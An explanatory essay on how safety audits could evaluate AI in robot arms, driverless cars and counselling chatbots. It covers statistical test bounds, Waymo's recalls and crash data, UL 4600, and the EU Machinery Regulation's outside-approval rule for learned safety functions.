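# Safety audits for AI in physical products and counselling tools: what they would have to check

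## What a safety audit is, and what changes when the product contains AI

A safety audit examines a product, or the organisation that makes it, to find out whether it meets stated safety criteria. Inspectors have long audited machinery, aircraft and medical devices. Many of the products they now examine contain AI, including self-driving cars, factory machines that use cameras to detect people, and toys that hold conversations. Chatbots used for counselling are only software, but a bad reply at the wrong moment can lead to someone's death, and lawmakers have begun to ask for audits of these too.

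A robot arm in a factory must stop before it hits a person who comes close, and a chatbot for people who want to talk about their troubles must recognise when a user intends suicide.

### Who checks, and what they examine

The American National Standards Institute's guide *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained* follows the international standard ISO 19011 in defining an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria. Without criteria, an auditor can offer only an opinion. Audits vary in how independent the auditor is. In a first-party audit, the maker checks itself, as when the robot company's own staff review the arm's stopping tests. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier. A car manufacturer, for example, might send engineers to the robot company before buying two hundred arms. In a third-party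 audit, a body independent of both maker and buyer does the checking. For the chatbot, the three auditors would be the developer's safety team, a health service considering offering it to patients, and an outside examiner.

Under the standard wording, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, an auditor can show independence by having no responsibility for the activity under audit. This is a fairly weak requirement, since an auditor can meet it while depending on the maker's fees for income. That weakness matters in the case of the French breast implants.

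A safety auditor examines the product, the maker's process and the maker's claims. To test the product, the auditor might push a dummy hand towards a machine's moving arm and measure how far away the arm stops, or send a chatbot a few hundred messages like those people in crisis write and read the replies. To check the process, the auditor reads design records and interviews staff to find out who drew up the list of dangers, who can overrule the safety engineer, and what happens when somebody reports a near miss. The auditor also checks the evidence behind the maker's claims. If a company advertises that its chatbot catches 98 per cent of suicidal messages, the auditor asks who wrote the test messages, who decided which of them were suicidal, and whether the company ran the test five times and published the best result.

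There is a good case for auditing both the company's process and the product itself, because an orderly process can still produce a dangerous product, and a product can pass every test in the set and fail the next one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose roughly this approach for the companies that build the most capable AI models. They argue that the auditor needs confidential information, because public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company held back a bad result.

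Different bodies can do different parts of an audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and examines who does each part in nine American auditing regimes. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state only judges the auditors.

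For engineers who work on industrial control systems, a "functional safety audit" only checks whether a company followed its own procedures, according to Operations Engineer's *Safety all the way through*. A separate "assessment" judges whether the system has achieved safety. The word "audit" can therefore mislead, and anyone who hears that a machine passed one should ask which of the two took place.

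### From hazard to verdict

The ordinary chain starts with a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. For the arm, it is a heavy piece of metal moving through a space where someone may put a hand. For the chatbot, it is a reply that ignores or encourages a user's plan to die. Risk also takes into account how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, and gives an example for a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The hazard is biased text, the severity is "critical", and the likelihood is between one in a thousand and one in ten, a hundredfold range. Khlaaf means this only as an informal illustration, but it gives a fair idea of how imprecise an estimate can be when nobody has counted how often something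 happens.

Machine builders have a quicker method, described in a guide to machine controls by IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The builder answers three questions: whether the injury would be irreversible, such as the loss of a limb; whether the operator is in the danger zone for long periods or often, say more than once every fifteen minutes; and whether the operator could still avoid the accident, perhaps because the machine moves slowly. The answers determine how reliable the protection has to be. A fast, heavy arm that runs beside a worker all shift needs highly reliable protection. The questions also apply reasonably well to chatbots, though they were written for machines: suicide is irreversible, some users talk to a chatbot every day, and a person in crisis will find it hard to disregard a harmful reply.

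Injury records would help an auditor estimate the likelihood of harm, but few exist for AI. OPSS's *AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety* (2025), a summary of research for the UK's product safety regulator, reports limited evidence of physical harm from AI in consumer products, but growing evidence of other harms such as privacy violations. The limited evidence could mean that physical injuries are rare, or that nobody recorded their cause.

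Once the risk is clear enough, somebody has to turn it into a requirement. The requirement often describes a safety function, which is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. It states what the function must do and how dependably. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022), from the international standards body for electrical equipment, gives the example of a pressure vessel with a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers express the required dependability as the factor by which the function cuts the risk. If an unprotected machine would kill someone about once in ten years, a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would lengthen the expected interval to about 800 years, but would not make the accident less severe.

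OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a suitable function for the arm in its technical manual. Sensors detect an approaching person, and the arm slows, then stops before contact can happen. A comparable requirement for the chatbot, though much vaguer than the one about the valve, might be that when a user expresses an intention to die, the chatbot must drop the ordinary conversation and direct the user to human help.

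The next part of an audit is evidence. For robots, OSHA's manual calls for a review of the written risk assessment, the drawings, the settings of the safety functions and the sensor tests, plus measured contact forces where the design allows the robot to touch people. It warns employers that trusting the installer or doing a simple visual inspection is not enough.

For complicated systems, the maker may assemble all this into a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A folder of test reports lacks that argument. For the arm, the argument might be that it cannot hit anyone if it stops in time, and that it stops in time if the scanner detects every person at two metres and the brakes act within half a second. The maker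 would support this with scanner tests, brake tests and an explanation of why nobody can get in from behind. An auditor can challenge any step. The case covers only the environment it was written for, so a case for an arm in a closed-off corner of a factory does not cover the same arm in a school workshop.

After the auditor gives a verdict and the product goes on sale, post-market monitoring collects evidence on failures and injuries in actual use. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, treat this as indispensable for automated vehicles because developers cannot foresee every situation on the road. They write that in severe cases, a good safety culture means grounding the whole fleet until the fault is fixed.

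### Random and systematic failure

A relay in the arm's stop circuit can wear out, which engineers call a random hardware failure. Nobody knows when a particular relay will fail, but its manufacturer can measure how long such relays last on average before a dangerous failure, and the designer can allow for this by fitting two relays or adding a self-test.

Now suppose the designer forgot that people sometimes kneel, and set the scanner's beam at waist height. Every arm of that model has the fault from its first day and will fail whenever somebody kneels in front of it. A second scanner at the same height would not help. This is a systematic failure, a fault in the specification, design or software that stays until someone changes the design.

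Systematic failures turned out to matter a great deal. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failure, until more complex systems forced them to look beyond it. It cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44 per cent of them, in design and implementation in 15 per cent, and in changes after the system went into service in 20 per cent. These shares are imprecise because the sample is small (44 per cent is fifteen incidents), but a large part of the trouble arose before the equipment went into service.

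Design faults, unlike wear, don't cause failures at a measurable rate, so civil aviation treats software differently from hardware. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that hardware has a numerical limit on how often it may fail. Software has no such limit, but its developers must follow a process that becomes more rigorous as the potential harm becomes more severe. People who check the software therefore spend a lot of time on the records of that process.

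### What a learned component changes

Suppose the robot company replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that has learned from many pictures to tell people from everything else. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. How much this matters depends on the network's job. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, sorts AI in safety-related systems by how the system uses it and by class of technology, to determine whether existing methods of risk reduction can apply. A network that only picks the arm's quickest path, while an ordinary scanner can still cut the power, is a much easier problem than one that decides whether a person is there.

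When the network does make that decision, the first problem is that the requirement is no longer complete. The scanner only had to stop if anything broke the beam. The camera system has to stop if there is a person, and nobody can write down what a person looks like in every posture, garment and light, which is why the network needs training. Nolte and colleagues cite an automotive standard that includes this limit in its definition of an AI model, which produces its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

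The chatbot is harder to evaluate than the camera. A human can look at the camera's picture afterwards and say whether somebody was in it, but whether "I just want it all to stop" expresses suicidal intent depends on what came before, and two clinicians may read it differently. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) lists evaluation without ground truth, meaning without a known right answer to score against, among the distinctive challenges of AI. Khlaaf's remedy is to state the conditions in which a system is meant to work and assess it within those. That looks workable for a robot arm in one corner of one factory, but general-purpose models have no such defined conditions, and Khlaaf thinks this has made their risks intractable to evaluate.

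An auditor of robots cannot just reuse the checks that developers use on chatbots, because an instruction with no harmful words can still produce a dangerous motion. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of AI in physical machines, that filters on a language model's text do not verify whether a movement is physically safe.

Repeating a test on a language model can also give a different result. The model has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the end of the conversation so far, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same message can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. If a chatbot misses suicidal intent in one reply out of twenty, a single trial has a 95% chance of not revealing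 the problem.

Pai points out that a trained model that no longer learns, such as the arm's network, gives the same output every time for exactly the same image, so Khlaaf goes too far in describing machine-learning models in general as non-deterministic. But a factory camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice, and Nolte and colleagues warn that slight variations in the input can change the output significantly. The network may detect a worker at one moment and miss them when a lamp flickers.

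So both products show probabilistic failure, meaning that they fail in some fraction of uses and nobody can predict which. Khlaaf argues against treating that fraction like the failure rate of a relay, because methods made for random failures do not uncover the design faults that cause systematic ones. Pai does give a learned component a numerical limit. In a worked example, a camera system that spots no-entry signs for pilots of taxiing aircraft may fail on at most two flights in 10,000. Khlaaf and Pai disagree less than this suggests, because Pai's figure is unrelated to wear and Pai expects the demands on the development process to remain alongside it. The component's failure rate is the combined frequency of the situations in which it gives a wrong answer.

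That makes the failure rate hard to certify. If the arm's network misses only people who kneel, it fails once in 10,000 approaches on an assembly line where one person in 10,000 approaches on their knees, but the same code fails once in ten in a repair bay where one in ten kneels. Similarly, a chatbot that catches plain statements but misses hints will look excellent on a test set of plain statements and do badly with teenagers who hint. An auditor therefore has to ask where the test situations came from before asking how many tests are needed to measure a rare failure, a question that developers of driverless cars have had to face. Machine learning causes only part of this problem. Nolte and colleagues stress that a car driven entirely by hand-written rules would also meet situations its designers never thought of.

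Updates can also change the product after the audit. A developer can exchange the model behind a chatbot, or rewrite its standing instructions, overnight and without the user noticing. Retraining can affect more than the behaviour it was meant to fix. Extra training on pictures of kneeling workers can alter how the arm's network responds to workers who stand, so retesting only the kneeling cases would not be enough. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They also want automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This seems practical for an arm that is updated once a year, but a chatbot that changes every week would lack a valid certificate most of the time unless retesting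 became automatic and cheap.

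## Driverless cars: how much failure-free driving shows that a failure is rare

A driverless car that has never killed anyone may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough for a death to be likely. An auditor reviewing a clean record therefore needs to know how high the true failure rate could still be. The auditor can calculate this with a short formula, which also works for robots and chatbots.

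### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails in any one trial with probability *p*, where a trial can be a mile of driving, an hour of operation or a conversation. If the trials are independent, the product passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor finds the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. That value is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at that level of confidence, because any higher rate would make *n* passes in a row even less likely.

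The bound is the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a hundred trials without a failure, the bound is about 3%. A chatbot that misses suicidal intent in one reply out of twenty has less than a 5% chance of getting through sixty trials without a miss.

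The 95% means that a product worse than the bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. The figure is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the product is safer than the bound.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to road deaths. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's 55 driverless cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without killing anyone. By the same formula, that record could not rule out a death rate about 200 times the human one.

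The distance required depends on how sure the auditor wants to be, and a larger fleet can cover it sooner. Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, but they would be on public roads before anyone knew whether they were safe enough. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for a component, which would cut the requirement to about 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to about 420 million. Testing for injuries would take far less driving, about four million miles without one, because human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

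A robot's safety function, such as the factory arm's stop, might have a target of one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that it meets this target, the maker needs about 3 million failure-free hours, which 1,000 robots running around the clock would complete in 125 days and ten prototypes in 34 years. Counting hours also overstates the evidence for a function that only has to work when somebody comes close. If each arm meets one person a day, those 3 million hours include only 125,000 approaches, so an auditor checking a camera that has to recognise people should count approaches.

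Showing that a chatbot gives a harmful reply in no more than one of every 10,000 crisis conversations requires about 30,000 conversations without a harmful reply. A computer can produce that many test conversations fairly quickly, although they may resemble one another too closely to count as independent.

### When something does go wrong

A real fleet will have failures, and each one lengthens the test. After *k* failures, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock give the general formula, and the 3 in 3/*n* grows with *k* as follows.

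| Failures seen | Replaces the 3 | Miles (1.09 deaths per 100 million) | Robot hours (1 per million) | Crisis conversations (1 per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 3.0 million | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 4.7 million | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million | 7.8 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion | 17.0 million | 170,000 |

Three deaths in 711 million miles is about 0.42 per 100 million miles, less than 40% of the human rate. So a fleet with three deaths must have had a much lower death rate than human drivers before anyone can say with this confidence that it is no worse.

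The maker also has to set the length of the test in advance. If it restarts its count after every failure, saying it has repaired the fault, it will eventually get a failure-free run of the required length even if the repairs did nothing. An auditor should ask for the results of every run, including those that ended in failure.

The easiest task Kalra and Paddock consider is showing that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. If the cars kill 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers do, showing this by their method takes roughly 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before the cars go on sale. For deaths, these figures strongly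 support that conclusion.

### Updates, unfamiliar roads and shared faults

The formula treats every mile as a trial of the same product, but a software update can change how the car drives. In December 2025, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles after some of them had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and the software began to treat some stopped cars as blocking the bus.

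The miles Waymo drove before that release could not have revealed the problem, because the earlier software did not behave this way. On a strict reading, every release resets *n* to zero. Even a fleet that drives five million miles a week would need more than a year on one version to reach 275 million, and Waymo replaced this version about two months after its broad deployment. A developer can argue that an update changed only a small part of the system, so most of the old evidence still counts. That may often be true, but showing it requires an analysis of the change. In this case, a change to how the software predicted other road users' behaviour altered what the car did at a school bus, and such an analysis could overlook that kind of side effect.

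In its public comparisons of crash rates, Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its releases, because dividing them by release would leave too few for firm statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the cars have affected road safety so far. It gives much weaker evidence about the safety of the next release, and Waymo points to a separate internal process for approving new releases.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the product. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after this event and, as an interim remedy, restricted driving at times and places where a fast road might flood. If a car meets such water once in ten million miles, 275 million miles include only about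 27 encounters. Even if the car handled all of them well, its failure rate in such water could still be about one in ten.

The third assumption, independence, clearly fails when thousands of cars run the same code. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five events on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven human drivers might have decided differently from one another, but cars running identical software will tend to respond to similar cones in the same way.

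This clustering makes a failure-free record weaker evidence. If each dangerous situation causes seven cars to fail on average, the number of independent events is a seventh of the number of failures, and the bound rises from 3/*n* to 21/*n*. The fleet would then need about 1.9 billion failure-free miles instead of 275 million. Nobody knows the average number of failures per situation in advance, so an auditor cannot simply correct for it. The auditor can instead check how varied the miles were and give less weight to repeated trips along the same street.

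### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, should expect only about an even chance that it will run for another thousand without failing. Confidence in a much longer period requires evidence from outside the test, such as a simple design, a history of similar systems or a mathematical proof about part of the code.

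Bayes' rule combines such prior evidence with test results. It normally requires an assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate was before the test, which hardly anyone can do honestly. Researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits to one or two modest statements and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

Suppose an assessor believes, before any driving, that there is a 90% chance that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Assume pessimistically that a good fleet only just meets that standard, and that a bad one is only slightly worse than human drivers, which makes it hardest to rule out with a clean record. The assessor would then need about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. Starting from 50% instead of 90%, the assessor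 would need about 300 million, so the prior evidence would not have reduced the miles required by the rule of three. (A Bayesian's 95% differs slightly in meaning from the 95% in the rule of three, but the comparison is fair enough.) The reduction therefore depends mostly on the 90% figure. An auditor would have to ask who chose it, and whether a company with the same design process and a worse car would have chosen it too.

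Simulation can create dangerous situations that are rare on the road. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, a simulator can stage ten million versions of it without any driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are useful evidence about crashes that humans cause, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of crash that only a computer would cause, because the reconstructed crashes included none of those.

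Estimating collisions per mile from a simulation also requires knowing how often the simulated situation occurs on real roads. If a child runs into the road once in 100,000 miles, and the car hits the child in one of 10,000 simulated runs, the estimate is one collision in a billion miles. The estimate is wrong if either figure is wrong, and more runs will not correct a simulator in which every child runs at the same speed.

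He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose to turn this kind of estimate into a guarantee. They define a system's residual risk as the share of possible scenarios in which it fails, weighted by how often each scenario occurs. They aim to prove that this risk is below a threshold chosen beforehand, and then to keep lowering the threshold as the system improves. For comparison, they cite existing thresholds of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects.

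A proof about average risk is less demanding than a proof that a car will never crash, which He and colleagues think nobody can currently provide for a car in real traffic. It is still more rigorous than ordinary simulation, which they criticise for underestimating risk when the simulated world differs from the real one. The hard part is getting a trustworthy account of how often each scenario happens. If flooded roads are missing from that account, or appear in it too rarely, the bound on risk can be too low even when the mathematics is correct. He and colleagues offer a roadmap with open problems, so an auditor could not yet expect a carmaker to provide such a proof.

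### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo says that it has too few miles to compare its cars with human drivers on deaths alone. It therefore counts deaths together with serious injuries, and does not conclude that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

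For that combined category, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55. This works out to about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the upper confidence bound is 7.75 divided by 271.3 million miles, or about 0.029 crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. Even at that bound, Waymo's rate is about 86% lower, assuming that the human figure is right and that the crashes are independent. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated.

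Waymo made these calculations itself and chose the human benchmark. It used police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raised the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% that are never reported to the police. These choices seem defensible, and Waymo publishes the underlying data so others can repeat the work. But the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage figures to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

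The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published an outside check in July 2026. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was less driving to measure.

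The researchers' main difficulty was that companies must report even some minor scrapes, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes, a total that included other companies' crashes, and 64 of the crashes they kept involved a Waymo car with no human supervisor. Such judgements could shift the result somewhat, though probably not enough to remove a gap of 68%. They say that reading every report by hand will not be sustainable as the fleets grow.

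In San Francisco, the reported reduction in crashes depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS reports only 35% fewer crashes of every kind that a person would report. Both figures can be right because the analyses cover different periods and outcomes, but a company that wanted a good headline would quote the 90% figure.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not use freeways during the study period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Its cars also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles now carry no passenger, according to Californian state data. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is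 inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This makes it unlikely that empty seats explain most of the difference.

No comparable check is possible for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The study counted 50 relevant crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but nobody can judge those counts without knowing how far the cars drove. Even for Waymo, IIHS had to rely on the company's own mileage figures.

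### The school buses again

The school-bus fault would not have shown up in any of these comparisons, because no car hit anyone. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, and its engineers identified the cause in October. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) states that the regulator opened its investigation after a media report of one incident. The school district in Austin, Texas, had been keeping its own count. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter in which the district listed 19 incidents and asked the company to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times.

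Waymo had installed the corrected software in every affected car by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who helps the software interpret unclear situations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the question was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Because the Waymo car's error came from a person, a test of the driving software alone would have missed it.

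Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that NHTSA was examining whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents happened after the fix was installed. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has had no citation over a school bus since March. That is encouraging, though citations depend on a camera or a police officer being there, and schools close for the summer.

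### What the outside auditors examined

Waymo has paid TÜV SÜD, a large German testing and certification company, for independent audits that the law did not require. Waymo (2024) announced the first, a review of its programme for working with police and fire crews. Waymo (2025) announced two more in November 2025, one covering remote assistance and the other covering how the company builds and manages its safety case.

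For the safety case, the auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check whether employees followed the policies. For remote assistance, they also spent several days on site watching the work. They compared their findings with an international standard on assurance arguments and guidance from an industry consortium, and confirmed that Waymo conformed. The company's account mentions no test drives and no independent estimate of a failure rate. Industrial control engineers would call this an audit of procedures rather than an assessment of safety.

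Two months after Waymo announced the result, the remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. One mistake does not show that the audit was careless, because even a well-run programme will make some. But a buyer or regulator would want to know how many wrong answers the assistants give per thousand questions, and they can't learn that from the programme's conformity with good practice.

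UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020, centers on a safety case that the developer must keep up to date throughout the product's life. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore both conform while aiming for very different death rates. The standard requires certain documents, such as a hazard log, but lets developers choose most of their methods.

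ULSE's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* confirms that conformance involves both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the substantive technical review is part of the self-assessment, which draws on expertise within the development team. The independent assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence. For the school-bus hazard, the assessor might check that it appears in the log, that the safety case claims the car will stay stopped, and that this claim is linked to test results from the current release. The developers would be mostly responsible for checking whether those tests included a bus that the car seemed to be blocking, because that is a technical question.

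This is still worth doing, because a careful outsider can find real defects, such as a missing hazard or a test result from an old release, without knowing how to build a car. But the assessor need not be an outsider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* notes that an employee of the company may do the job, in which case the result is not a third-party audit. The standard also does not require the developer to show the safety case to the public or to any other company, and the assessment report states how far the developer met the requirements without revealing the argument. European law is stricter about some factory machines and requires an outside body to check safety functions that a machine has learned.

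## Factory machines: the European rule that an outside body must check learned safety functions

From 20 January 2027, a company that sells a robot arm in the European Union will need an outside body's approval if the arm relies on machine learning to avoid hitting people. The rule comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation for short, which replaces a directive from 2006. (The text as first printed gives the start date as 14 January.)

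For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing before sale that a product meets the safety requirements. It assesses the risks, writes a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outside review is required. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. Makers of products in Part B, which include circular saws, metal presses and devices that detect people, may still do the assessment themselves if they follow a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) that covers every relevant requirement. For anything in Part A, the manufacturer must use a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU state has authorised to do such assessments.

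Part A is a short list that includes vehicle lifts, guards for drive shafts and two entries on AI. One covers safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", such as a camera unit that robot makers buy separately. The other covers machines with such a system built in. So a manufacturer can do its own assessment of a laser scanner that stops a robot arm whenever something breaks its beam, provided the scanner follows a suitable standard, but may need outside approval for a camera that does the same job with a neural network.

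In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council say that learned systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other devices, and that these traits "might considerably increase" the probability and severity of harm. They infer this from the nature of the technology and cite no record of accidents.

### What the law requires of the machine

A notified body checks the system against the safety requirements in Annex III. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space. This is fairly easy to test for the arm, because the maker can draw the space on a floor plan and put hard limits on the joints. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The regulation does not specify whether a worker should be able to do this with a button, or whether it is enough for a developer to send a new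 version a month later.

Software that ensures a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. If the camera misses a kneeling worker, the data might show whether the network failed to detect anyone or detected a person and reacted too late. But the data may be used only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this clause gives an injured worker no access to them. A separate log of software versions must be kept for five years. An authority investigating an accident three years later could find out which version was running, but the data on its decisions might be gone.

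Annex III also covers psychological stress. Manufacturers must adapt their measures against dangerous contact and the stress of interacting with a machine to suit people who share a space with it, whether or not they work with it directly. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand. The stress requirement addresses a real problem, because an arm that swings towards a worker's face two hundred times a shift and always stops 30 centimetres short would pass any test of contact forces. But the requirement sets no limit on stress, so an auditor could survey the workers or count how often they flinch, but would have to invent a pass mark.

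The Machinery Regulation sets no acceptable failure rate. Annex III states that errors in the logic of a control system "shall not lead to hazardous situations". A learned component that fails to detect even one person in a million cannot literally meet that requirement. The annex's general principles allow for this by requiring the design to come as close as possible to an objective that the state of the art cannot meet. The manufacturer and the notified body have to decide what failure rate is close enough.

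### One assessment, step by step

Suppose the robot company wants to sell an arm with a built-in camera that stops the arm when someone comes near. The company begins with a risk assessment. It defines the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, estimates the risks and reduces them. It must also consider software updates it already plans.

The results go into the technical file, together with drawings, test reports and an account of how the company trained and tested the network. The company must keep the file for ten years, and an authority can ask for the source code if that is needed to check compliance. An auditor would learn fairly little from a neural network's code, and more from the training and test pictures. The regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, but a network stores what it has learned in a great many numbers that nobody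 can read in that way.

The company then chooses a procedure. For a product made in series, the obvious choice is type examination, in which a notified body studies the file and a specimen, and runs or witnesses tests. If the design meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate; if not, it must withhold the certificate and ask for corrections. The company then checks that the arms it builds match the approved design. Alternatively, a notified body could approve and monitor the company's whole quality system. This might suit software that changes often, although the body would then examine the process more than the product. A third procedure, examining each machine individually, makes sense mainly for one-off installations.

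During testing, the notified body has the same statistical problem as the developers of driverless cars. To be 95% confident that the camera misses no more than one approach in 100,000, it would need 300,000 approaches without a miss. A rig that pushed a dummy towards the arm once a minute, running continuously, would take about seven months, and the dummies would vary little in appearance. Recorded video is quicker, but the body then has to find out who filmed it and whether it includes postures such as kneeling. The regulation prescribes no number of tests, and without a harmonised standard for learned safety functions, two competent bodies could ask for very different amounts of evidence, while the manufacturer chooses which body to use and pays its fee.

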